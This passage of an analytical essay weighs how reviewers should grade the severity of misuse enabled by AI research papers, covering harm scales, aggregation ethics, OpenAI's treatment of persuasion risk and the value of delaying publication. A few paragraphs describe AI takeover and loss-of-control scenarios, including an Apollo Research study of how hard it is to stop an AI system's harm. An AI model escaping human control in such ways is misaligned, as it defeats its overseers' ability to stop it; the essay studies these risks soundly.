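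The prohibition does not cover most AI papers because it exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a US list of concern is involved. The policy does apply if someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials will monitor the use of AI in this field rather than ban it. A hazard review could drop the exemption and check whether a published model would help someone achieve any of the seven outcomes. The policy also suggests that journal editors consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work.

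Biosecurity researchers have also proposed sorting biological data into tiers, with open access for most data and tight controls on the small part from which a model could learn to make a pathogen more dangerous. These tiers would fit AI research better than a list of laboratory experiments, because authors often release a dataset with a paper. But the tiers would be based on what a model could learn from the data, so a reviewer would still have to estimate how many people might die as a result.

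### Facts that experts can check

The best reason to keep these scales separate is that specialists can check most of their inputs. An engineer can test whether an attack needs a password. A privacy officer can see whether a file contains names, a bank can confirm how much money it froze, and a virologist can say whether a mutation defeats a vaccine. A common scale requires judgements that nobody can check in the same way, such as whether riots in several cities are as bad as twenty deaths.

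Grading takes judgement even when it rests on checkable facts. ENISA's experts decided that health data should start at 4 and financial data at 3, and no measurement could prove them right. Trained raters sometimes give the same flaw different CVSS scores. But two privacy experts who disagree about a leak can usually find the term on which they differ and look at the evidence together, while a privacy expert and a virologist who disagree about whether the leak is worse than an outbreak don't know enough about each other's fields to correct each other.

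Separate scales can also make finer distinctions than a common scale. The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost about $2.5 billion, which puts it on level 2 of the Harm Severity Levels, the same level as the gas attack that kills three hundred people. Nearly every fraud that costs between $10 million and $200 million is on level 1. A fraud expert sorting thirty papers would learn little from a scale that gave most of them the same grade.

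Each specialist scale also helps its users make a particular decision. A hospital's technicians treat a high CVSS score as a reason to repair a flaw soon, and a company treats a high ENISA score as a reason to warn its customers. This advantage only partly carries over to reviewers of papers, because they have a different decision to make. But knowing that a harm depends on one unrepaired flaw, or on how easily someone could identify the patients, helps them decide what to cut.

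Separate scales are harder to maintain when a single misuse causes several kinds of harm. The hospital attack is a cyberattack that also kills two people and makes private records inaccessible, so CVSS, the Cyber Monitoring Centre's categories and ENISA's formula each describe part of it. If the reviewer uses only one, the choice of harm class may affect the grade more than the facts do, but if the reviewer uses all three, someone still has to combine the results. Even the specialist scales are not strictly limited to one class of harm. CNIL's privacy levels include debts, divorce and murder, which makes them a rough common scale in words.

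### Values without a common unit

Some defenders of separate scales argue that no common scale could be right, because lives, money and secrets have no shared unit. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*. Harms to incommensurable values can still sometimes be compared. For example, leaking one person's email address is plainly less bad than a massacre.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), used "incommensurable" in a stronger sense. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. His test is to look for a third option that is better than one of the two but not better than the other. The test works equally well for harms.

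Suppose a reviewer thinks that neither the gas attack nor the exposure of two million diagnoses is worse than the other. Now suppose the gas attack kills 301 people instead of 300. That makes the attack worse, so if the two harms had been exactly equal, it would now be worse than the exposure. Many people would find that one more death does not settle which harm is worse. On Raz's account, the two harms were therefore never equal, and no exchange rate between them could be correct.

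A reviewer might hesitate in the same way because they lack information. For example, nobody may know how many patients lost their jobs, and a survey that found 40,000 would show that the exposure was worse. In that case the comparison is difficult but possible, and it needs more research. The two harms might be incommensurable only if the reviewer knows what happened to every patient and every passenger and still cannot call either harm worse.

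Sceptics reply that even this reviewer may not know how much privacy really matters compared with life. Ruth Chang answered a similar objection in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with an example about taste. You may find that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea is still not better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that you simply don't know which one you prefer. Chang concluded that such things can be *on a par*, a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

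The example is persuasive about tea, but it supports the sceptic's opponents less well in a hazard review, because people have special authority about their own tastes that a panel lacks about what exposure does to a stranger. Parity is also a way of comparing things, so Chang's view implies at most that some close pairs of harms have no correct order, not that reviewers should refuse to compare harms of different classes.

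### Two papers and one free reviewer

Suppose an editor has the hospital paper and the matching paper, and a reviewer with time for only one. The flaws that the hospital code finds score 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, and the exposure of the psychiatric records scores 5 out of a possible 6 on ENISA's formula. Both scores are in the top band of their scales. The editor might send the hospital paper because 9.3 is 93% of the maximum and 5 is only 83%. Comparing the percentages would create a common scale, but a bad one, because nobody ever decided that a tenth of the CVSS range was equivalent to a tenth of ENISA's.

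Defenders of separate scales can reply that reviewers have to choose between different kinds of harm less often than it seems, because expertise is divided in the same way as the scales. A virologist can contribute little to the review of a paper on matching records, so each field can have its own reviewers and its own queue. But someone has to decide how many reviewers to recruit for each field, and that means judging how much each kind of harm matters. If a conference recruits five reviewers for privacy and five for weapons, then receives forty privacy papers and three weapons papers, a high-risk privacy paper may go unread while a low-risk weapons paper gets a specialist.

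When one reviewer could handle either paper, the editor has to go back to the facts behind the grades. In the hospital attack, two people die and 60,000 wait longer for treatment, but the hospitals recover their files. In the privacy case, nobody is known to die, but 5,000 people lose their jobs and two million can never make their diagnoses secret again. The specialist scales help establish these facts, but the editor still has to weigh them, even though enough such choices would imply a price for a life. I would send the reviewer the matching paper, because far more people would suffer serious and lasting harm, but giving more weight to the two deaths would not be an obvious mistake.

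If the editor has all the facts and still thinks that neither harm is worse, drawing lots is a fair way to choose. It would be a poor way to choose between the gas attack and a theft of €400, because anyone can tell which of those is worse, even though no specialist scale can compare them.

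## Whether small harms to many people add up

An editor choosing between a fraud paper and a weapons paper may have to compare a small loss for a great many people with the deaths of a few. Suppose criminals could use one technique to take $500 from each of ten million people, and an attacker could use another to kill 50. Which misuse is worse depends on the measure:

| Measure | Theft from ten million people | Attack that kills 50 | Which is worse |
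|---|---|---|---|
| Money taken | $5 billion | None | Theft |
| Deaths | None | 50 | Attack |
| Worst-off victim | Loses $500 | Dies | Attack |
| Harm Severity Levels | Level 2 | Level 2 | Neither |
| SB 53 | Over the threshold only if it is a single incident | Over the threshold if one more person is killed or seriously injured | Depends on the details |

An editor who compares total dollars can also assign a dollar value to the deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's value per life, 50 deaths equal a loss of $710 million. The theft is worse than the deaths if a life is valued at less than $100 million, the figure implied by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

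The thefts total $5 billion, five times SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a single incident. But if 300 gangs each steal an equal share, each takes about $17 million, and no single incident comes close to the threshold.

Philosophers disagree about whether many small losses, each far less bad than a death, can together be worse than one death. They call this the problem of *aggregation*.

### Adding everything up

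Full aggregation is the view that enough small losses can outweigh any death. Norcross (1997) defended it in *Comparing Harms* with a chain of comparisons. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations. Those are less bad than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If every link holds, and "less bad than" carries over from one link to the next, then one death is less bad than some finite number of headaches.

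Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the comparisons in the chain or deny that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Rejecting the comparison at death means believing that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone else in the universe. To show the problem with denying transitivity, Norcross imagined a tram driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, every choice is worse than one of the others. An editor could not rank three papers whose harms were related in this way.

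Norcross also pointed out that people already accept some extra deaths so that millions of drivers can arrive sooner. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives each year, yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) uses risk to argue that one death is better than five million people each having a headache for a day. Its first premise is that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because about five of them would die. Its second premise is that it is better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have the headache.

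The same reasoning applies to the theft. Fifty deaths among ten million people amount to a five-in-a-million risk of death for each person. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, an average American would pay about $71 to avoid that risk, so nearly everyone would rather run it than lose $500. By this argument, the theft is about seven times as bad as the attack.

The argument is weaker if the attack would hit one known town, because the ten million would then not face the risk themselves. Even if anyone could be a victim, 50 people would still die, and the gamble having been a good one would do little to make up for that. Some philosophers hold that a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects, but they disagree about whether to weigh people's risks beforehand or their harms afterwards. Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that weighing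 risks beforehand gives moral importance to irrelevant information about who people are, while weighing harms afterwards gives the wrong answers about some risks that a society imposes on its members. Suikkanen proposed counting both the harm that happens and the risk people had to live under.

Full aggregation also gives an editor less guidance than it seems to. The chain shows that some number of $500 losses is worse than 50 deaths, but the editor needs an exchange rate to show that ten million is enough. It also has consequences that many people will not accept. A spam technique that wasted five minutes for each of a billion people would use up about 9,500 years. That is as much time as 240 people lose if they each die forty years early, so an editor who added up hours would review the spam paper before the weapons paper.

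### One person at a time

T. M. Scanlon resisted this kind of adding up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his best-known example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a man called Jones and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can either interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes to free him or wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the passage and doubted, at least half in jest, that ordinary people would agree.

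Scanlon's reason is that people can object to a rule only because of what it does to individuals. Each viewer loses at most 15 minutes of football, and the viewers cannot combine their complaints into a bigger one, because nobody suffers the total. In the editor's case, each fraud victim can complain of losing $500, and each attack victim of losing their life. So the weapons paper goes first, and it would still go first if the fraud reached a billion people.

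This works less well when the harms are equally grave. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, objected that a rule that considers people only one at a time may require rescuers to give everyone an equal chance of being saved, even when that saves fewer lives. The editor would have the same problem with one paper that could kill 50 people and another that could kill one. The worst-off victim dies in both cases, so the editor might have to toss a coin. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quoted Scanlon as saying that, when he finished the book, he was "under no illusion" that he had solved this problem.

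### Counting only the claims that come close

Scanlon also defends a compromise in which lesser harms can add up to outweigh a greater one, but only if each is close enough to it in gravity. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Someone's claim to be helped is stronger the more they stand to lose and the worse off they would be without help. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One should then satisfy the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength, and ignore the irrelevant ones.

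*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) gives a test for whether a weaker claim is relevant to a stranger's stronger one. It is relevant if the person who has it would be morally permitted to put their own interest first. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend their money on their own cure instead of saving a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death, and enough cases of it can outweigh one death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches never count against a life.

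Many people seem to judge harms this way. In an online survey of 532 people, 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a life but that no number of headaches could. Only 4% said that enough of either could, and 31% said that neither ever could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so other groups may answer differently. Voorhoeve also pointed to Oregon, where officials in 1990 ranked treatments for poor patients by cost-effectiveness and outraged the public by placing tooth capping above treatment for life-threatening appendicitis.

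The test gives different answers for different victims of the theft. It would be wrong for a financially comfortable person to let a stranger die to keep $500, so most of the ten million claims don't count. But $500 may be a month's rent or a supply of insulin, and a parent who kept it to avoid eviction would do nothing wrong. Suppose 1% of the victims lose their homes. The editor then has to compare 100,000 evictions with 50 deaths, and the theft is worse if 2,000 evictions are worse than one death. The other victims' $4.95 billion in losses makes no difference. An editor who held this view would need to know how the theft affects the poorest victims, which can't be learned from the average loss of $500.

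Under limited aggregation, the choice between two groups can depend on whether a third also needs help, which is awkward for anyone ranking a queue of papers. In an example that Voorhoeve takes from critics, a thousand people face paraplegia, a billion will each lose a finger, and one person faces death. If only the first two groups need help, the view implies that one should save the fingers. If the dying person can also be saved, lost fingers are no longer relevant, and one should prevent the paraplegia instead. At a conference, a weapons paper that arrived late could therefore reverse the order of two other papers, even if it was not the one sent to the specialist.

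Voorhoeve replied that promises have the same effect. You may keep your spare room to yourself even if a refugee needs it. If you have promised the room to an old friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may give it to the refugee instead of the friend. The promise changes what you should do even though you break it. This reply makes the reversal less strange, but an editor might still want a ranking that doesn't reverse. Comparing every harm with a fixed reference, such as one death, would prevent reversals, but then $500 losses would never count, and the editor could not rank two papers that could enable only ordinary fraud.

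For simplicity, Voorhoeve considered only natural harms whose effects are known in advance. A hazard review deals with crimes that may never happen, so the principle needs an added rule for risk. Mann (2026) later developed and defended a version of the view in a doctoral thesis.

### Whether diffuse harms can build into a catastrophe

So far we have assumed that the $500 losses lead to no other harm. If enough of them could help to bring down a banking system or a government, even someone who cared only about deaths would have to count them.

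Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argued that small harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe. On this *accumulative* hypothesis, disruptions gradually weaken the systems that people rely on, until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. The more usual scenario is a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Kasirzadeh compared the accumulation of harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up to a large total.

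The argument depends on a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source start rioting, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

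That sequence explains how earlier damage could make a blackout much worse. But a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is already a casualty-scale harm, so the scenario is weaker evidence that diffuse harms could cause a collapse without a casualty-scale harm. It also assumes that every repair attempt fails. Kasirzadeh acknowledged that researchers still have to model these feedback effects and check the models against historical data and experiments.

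The opposing argument is that people notice damage and respond to it. The first objection Kasirzadeh considers is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. The reply is that today's economies are so interconnected that a local failure can quickly become global, as happened with the COVID-19 pandemic.

Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support both sides. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover spread to thousands of other organisations, much as Kasirzadeh described, but the carmaker resumed production after some weeks. Americans' reported losses to online fraud in 2025 were more than three times the imagined theft, and the banks kept operating. Lawmakers also responded to AI risks with SB 53 and the EU's code. But corrections can be slow, as when Doubao kept citing false pages after researchers had deleted them.

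None of this rules out the accumulative hypothesis, because a society approaching a breaking point may look much like one that is coping. Slower recovery from each similar shock would be better evidence. Until someone finds it, an editor has little basis for treating every paper that could enable fraud as a small step towards collapse. An editor could more reasonably look for papers that could damage the means of recovery, such as the systems banks use to spot fraud or the sources people use to check the news. Persuasion is a clear example, since people who believe a falsehood may see nothing to correct.

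### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. A model would have reached the top level, Critical, if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed what would replace it: the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also left persuasion off its secondary list for further study, which includes nuclear weapons.

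In the new framework, OpenAI explained that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It added that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of its five criteria they failed. The most likely one is the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A campaign that slowly turned voters against vaccines would not be felt at once, and health officials could try to win them back. Persuasion risks may also have failed the requirement that a risk be measurable. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher who defended the decision said that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories, so the ability to persuade is not harmful in itself.

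Critics thought the criteria had led to the wrong result. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to particular people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. Her argument concerns how severely the worst-off victims are harmed, which a threshold of thousands of casualties does not take into account. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society had to provide part of the response but thought OpenAI still had to do its own part.

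Regulators and a rival company then moved in the other direction. That April, members of the European Parliament were worried because the latest draft of the EU's code had made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final text, in July, included harmful manipulation among the four risks that companies must always analyse. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, for cases where it could be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

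Persuasion returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that the company wrote to meet its legal duties. That document defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. The law is the most likely reason for the change, because the document's four risk categories are the same four that the EU's code makes compulsory. OpenAI's own framework still left persuasion out.

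Harmful manipulation is also the only one of the four without levels. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor how people use its models after release. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI graded this kind of harm, then left it off its list, then included it on a list without a grade. These changes came from OpenAI's criteria for deciding which risks to grade and from its legal obligations. Nobody had shown that manipulation had become less harmful and then more harmful.

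A reviewer who applied OpenAI's criteria to a paper on persuasion would drop the grade and have no monitoring to put in its place.

### How much of the harm to charge to one paper

A paper can make a single event, such as a gas attack, more likely. Fraud happens every year whatever anyone publishes, so a paper mostly changes the amount. For a diffuse harm like fraud, the expected harm that publication adds is therefore easier to write as H₁ − H₀, where H₁ is the total harm expected with the paper and H₀ the total without it.

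Suppose criminals using older methods would take $500 each from ten million people a year, and the published technique raises the number of victims to twelve million. Total losses are then $6 billion a year, but the paper adds only $1 billion of that. Over five years it adds $5 billion, or $750 million if another team would have published the same technique nine months later.

Existing tests for models do not produce such a figure. OpenAI's "net new" criterion gives only a yes or no, and the company's governance framework does not specify how large a model's contribution to a harm must be to count as material.

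The subtraction gives odd results when several papers could contribute to the same crime. If a fraud needs both a voice-cloning method and a method for finding grandparents' phone numbers, withholding either paper prevents all of it, so each paper adds the whole $5 billion and the two figures sum to twice the harm. If either method alone is enough, withholding only one paper prevents nothing, so each paper adds zero. Both answers are right for a reviewer who can hold back only one paper. But in the second case, two reviewers working separately would publish both papers and the fraud would go ahead, so they need to consider the papers together.

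Long chains of small improvements are harder to assess. If fifty papers each contribute $100 million to the same $5 billion of fraud, a rule that exempts anything under $200 million exempts all fifty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this as a general feature of systemic risks, where responsibility is spread over so many people that ordinary ways of holding anyone accountable fail. A conference could set a limit for a whole line of research and review later papers more strictly as the total approached it, but researchers who submitted the fiftieth paper would have reason to complain that they faced stricter review because of the first forty-nine.

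No individual victim of the published technique could prove that the paper caused their loss. Of the twelve million people robbed each year, two million would have kept their money without the paper, so the chance that it made the difference to any given victim is one in six. A court that required causation to be more likely than not would reject every claim. Judges treat such evidence inconsistently, and *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (Sridharan, 2025) examines why they accept some kinds of statistics as proof of causation and reject others.

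A reviewer does not have to identify the two million people harmed. Norcross imagined a dictator who has condemned two prisoners to death. A computer is about to spare one at random, but an official unplugs it, so both die. Nobody can say which prisoner would have lived, and there may be no fact of the matter, but the official has still done something as bad as killing one person. Similarly, a reviewer can attribute losses of $1 billion a year to the paper without knowing who lost the money. The difficult part is estimating how much the criminals would have stolen without the paper.

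## What irreversibility adds to severity

Even after an editor has estimated how much money victims would lose to fraud enabled by a paper, it still seems to matter whether they get it back. The UN test counts a harm's "irremediable character" as part of its severity, and CNIL's privacy levels depend mostly on whether people can overcome the consequences. But "irreversible" can mean at least three different things, and one of them doesn't belong in a severity grade.

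### Three kinds of permanence

A victim may lose something they can never get back, such as their life, an eye or the years a dissident spends in prison. Society may change in a way it cannot undo, as when a new virus settles permanently in the human population. And researchers may release knowledge that nobody can withdraw, because other people have copied the paper or understood it.

A harm can be permanent for its victims but temporary for society. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from a think tank on emerging technology, illustrates this with ageing, which affects every member of a population although the population does not grow old and die. The gas attack in the railway station kills three hundred people, but the station reopens and the city carries on. A harm can also be small for each person but hard for society to reverse. If voice cloning made people across a country distrust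 phone calls from relatives, each person would lose little, but nobody would know how to restore the trust.

Released knowledge harms nobody by itself, but it can prolong a danger and leave people fewer chances to stop it. That is a reason to think hard about when to publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they withheld their methods for the cryptographic weaknesses they found in late 2026. But a reviewer can't infer from irreversibility how badly a victim would suffer.

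All three are matters of degree. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, distinguishes how far an effect would fade if people stopped causing it from how far they could reverse it if they tried. Distrust of phone calls might fade a few years after the fraud ended, even without a campaign to restore confidence, but the exposure of the psychiatric records would not fade while copies were for sale.

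### What victims and society can recover

The four harm classes differ on the first two kinds of permanence:

| Harm class | Can the victims recover? | Can society undo the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Some of the injured can, the dead cannot | Usually, after a single attack; perhaps never, after a pandemic |
| Privacy | They may find new jobs, but cannot make a diagnosis secret again | Lawmakers can restrict use of the data, but nobody can delete every copy |
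| Fraud | Yes, if a bank refunds them in time | Largely, once banks learn to recognise the trick |
| Cyber | Usually, if they have backups | Yes, where someone still maintains the software |

Cases within each row vary somewhat. A patch can't help patients who have already died, and it protects others only once it is installed on the machines. A pump or factory controller may run the same code for many years after its maker stops supporting it.

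Whether a privacy harm can be reversed depends partly on what leaks. A bank can replace a card number within a week, but nobody can replace a face, a genome or a medical history. A dissident whose pseudonym is exposed can choose a new one, but the government still knows who wrote the old posts. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) argued that outsiders sometimes cannot know whether a remedy is enough. If a court awarded $2,000 to each psychiatric patient whose records leaked, it would have no good way to find out whether the money made up for the exposure.

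A reviewer should grade fraud by the share of the lost money that victims are likely to get back. Most people rank fraud last among harms because money can be replaced, but that doesn't mean victims will be repaid.

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, rank eleven categories of harm from most to least irreversible. Physical and medical harm is third, harm to reputation or identity (which includes the loss of medical privacy) is fifth, digital harm is seventh, and financial harm is last. This ranking puts the four classes in the order weapons, privacy, cyber, fraud, which is roughly their order in the table above for the worst-off victims.

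The ranking works less well when applied to a particular paper. Damage to physical infrastructure ranks second, above bodily harm, partly because a collapsing bridge can kill people. A reviewer who read the ranks literally would treat a closed bridge as less reversible than a death, and a bruise as less reversible than a pensioner's lost home. The table's notes also seem to be misaligned with its rows, since the entry for bridges and dams has a comment about data breaches.

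Khan and Prithula also observe that ethical theories disagree about how much reversibility matters. Utilitarians give it great weight because lasting harms add up. They find it a minor factor in rights-based ethics, since violating a right is wrong even if someone repairs the damage. The rights-based position is still compatible with the UN test, because whether a company has wronged someone is a separate question from which wrongs it should act on first.

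### Permanence as a second axis

A reviewer could also plot permanence separately from severity. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) contains an influential early grid, but its axes are scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each member suffers, which can be endurable or terminal. At the personal level, a car theft is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. The local examples are a recession and a genocide, and the global ones are the thinning of the ozone layer and an existential risk.

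The grid has no separate category for harms that are endurable but permanent. An exposed diagnosis would share a cell with the stolen car, even though an insurer can replace the car and the exposure can't be undone. According to the IEET essay, a later version added a "transgenerational" level of scope. Damage that outlasts the present generation therefore counts as extra breadth, but lifelong damage to one person counts only as intensity, if it counts at all.

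Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, treated permanence separately from severity when sorting scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence, their measure of permanence, is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting any process it has already set off.

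The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of this kind, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate economic damage. It used dollars as a proxy for both severity and persistence, reasoning that worse disasters and longer ones cost more. It scored each from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, where 100 is about $550 trillion. A score of 62, or roughly $1.4 billion, marks the threshold between "deviation" and "bounded loss of control", which people can still contain at great cost. The team classed human extinction as "strict loss of control".

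But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence. They explained that the scenarios rarely had enough detail to price persistence separately, and that the two were nearly equivalent in these cases. Every point therefore has the same value on both axes, so the plot cannot show whether a harm could be severe and brief, or mild and persistent. The invented cases suggest that both are possible. The gas attack kills three hundred people, but the gas disperses within hours. The phone fraud could go on for years because hundreds of gangs have the code, but a bank can refund each theft.

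Persistence in this sense also differs from reversibility. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a row of dominoes partway through, without standing the fallen ones back up. A reviewer needs to know both how hard a misuse is to stop, which affects how many people it will eventually reach, and how far the harm to people it has already reached can be undone.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) explained why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. They considered choices such as whether to keep a redwood forest or open it to logging. If the authorities allow logging now and later discover that the forest was worth more standing, they cannot correct the mistake, but if they keep the forest, they can still log it next year. The economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the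 same year.

Keeping an option open has value even for people who never use it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gave the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that is too expensive to mine now, in case mining becomes cheaper. Waiting to cut down a forest or publish a paper has this value only if the drawbacks or benefits are uncertain, the step is irreversible, and people might learn more before taking it.

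Suppose a result is worth 10 units in each of two years. There is a 10% chance that it enables a misuse that nobody could stop after publication and that would do 150 units of harm in total. The authors can publish now, never publish, or wait a year to find out whether the result enables the misuse and publish only if it does not.

| Choice | Misuse is not real (90%) | Misuse is real (10%) | Expected value |
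|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers who can only approve or reject publication today would approve it, because 5 is better than 0, but they would miss the 4 extra units that waiting offers. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines this gain as the expected value of waiting minus that of the best choice available now. Even authors who cared only about the average outcome, and had no particular preference for caution, would wait.

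People seem to follow the same logic, at least in the laboratory. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that someone who expects to learn more before their next decision will make a less irreversible choice now.

The calculation assumes that waiting reveals the answer. If the authors knew no more after a year, they would face a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 15, so they would not publish, and they would lose the 5 units they could have had by publishing at the start. A partly reliable answer may not be good enough. Suppose a year of testing never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a real misuse. Each miss changes the outcome from 0 to −140, so waiting is worth 9 − 14*m*, where *m* is the share of real misuses that the tests miss. Waiting is better than publishing now only if the tests catch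 more than about 71% of real misuses.

For some papers, a year of private testing would reveal very little about the harm they could enable. A security team can test code that finds flaws in hospital systems, but it can't easily find out in private whether thousands of criminals would take up voice cloning. Charlier showed in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the information, using genetically modified organisms as an example.

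Economists have reached different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, depending on how they model learning about its harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models a society that learns about the risks of misuse over time, and finds that gradual adoption is best. In Gans (2024), regulators learn from real use. Faster adoption then reveals harms sooner, so it is generally better, especially if people can reverse it afterwards.

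Authors can sometimes arrange that kind of reversibility by offering a model through their own servers instead of releasing it. Suppose this gives users the same 10 units a year, the misuse would do 75 units of harm a year, and the authors would close the service after one year if the misuse proved real. The expected value is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 75) = 11.5, which is better than either waiting or open publication. The misuse would still do 150 units of harm over two years if nobody stopped it, so all of the improvement over open publication comes from being able to stop it. Authors can't do this with a mathematical proof, because anyone who has read it can use it.

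### Counting the same loss twice

One objection is that the size of the loss already includes irreversibility. A death is worse than a week in hospital mostly because it is permanent, so its permanence doesn't call for a further penalty. Sunstein similarly argues that if pollution would kill 200 people, the harm is more serious than if it only made them ill, and that irreversibility is "simply an aspect of seriousness". In health-years, too, a death at forty counts for more than an illness because it takes all the remaining years.

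The objection that a separate reversibility score can count the same fact twice is largely right. This happens when a reviewer gives a death the top grade for gravity and then adds points because it can't be reversed. To avoid this, the reviewer can include permanence in gravity and drop the reversibility score, or grade gravity by how bad the harm is while it lasts and reversibility by how long it will last. The second method works well for lost jobs and stolen savings, but it makes little sense for a death, because how bad a death is can't be separated from its permanence.

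Waiting still has value despite the objection. Take a second paper that is also worth 10 units a year, but whose misuse is certain and causes exactly 15 units of harm. Its expected loss is the same as in the worked example, and publishing it now also yields 5 units. But since there is nothing more to learn about its harm, waiting a year would only lose the first 10 units of benefit. A reviewer who knew only each paper's expected loss could not tell which one to delay.

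Even so, the 4 units don't justify raising the severity grade, because they come from ordinary arithmetic once waiting is included as a choice. The OECD warns against a similar mistake in environmental economics, where people sometimes treat the value of waiting as another part of a forest's value. A hazard review therefore has to allow "decide next year" as an answer.

### A holiday in Greece

Almost everything is irreversible in some sense. As Sunstein points out, a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. By that standard, even a refunded theft is irreversible, because the victim went without the money until the refund. If every harm counts as irreversible, a reviewer can't use the term to tell one paper from another.

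Sunstein asks how much it would cost to restore what people had, and whether the loss is large enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but it doesn't call for a special policy. American courts similarly require harm to be both irreparable and serious before they halt a project with a preliminary injunction. A reviewer could record how long recovery would take, what it would cost and who would pay, and ignore permanent losses that are trivial.

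Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility goes beyond cost and concerns things without a real substitute. A pensioner who lost €400 can be repaid in full, but no payment can give a dissident back the years spent in prison. Sunstein adds that such goods are not infinitely valuable, and that people trade them off against money all the time. The lack of a substitute is therefore a reason for the reviewer to describe the loss in words next to the grade, but it doesn't settle how high the grade should be.

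### The patients who cannot wait

Delaying publication can also do permanent harm. Suppose a paper describes a model that finds new antibiotics but might also help someone design toxins. If patients die of resistant infections during a year's delay, their deaths are as irreversible as deaths from a toxin attack. Delaying defensive tools can do permanent harm too. If criminals are already breaking into hospital computer systems, patients may die during a month without the code that finds the flaws.

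American courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, but they made an exception where an injunction would itself damage the environment. Blocking a logging road, for example, could stop foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. Sunstein concluded that officials usually face irreversible losses whichever option they choose, and have to compare how likely and how large those losses are.

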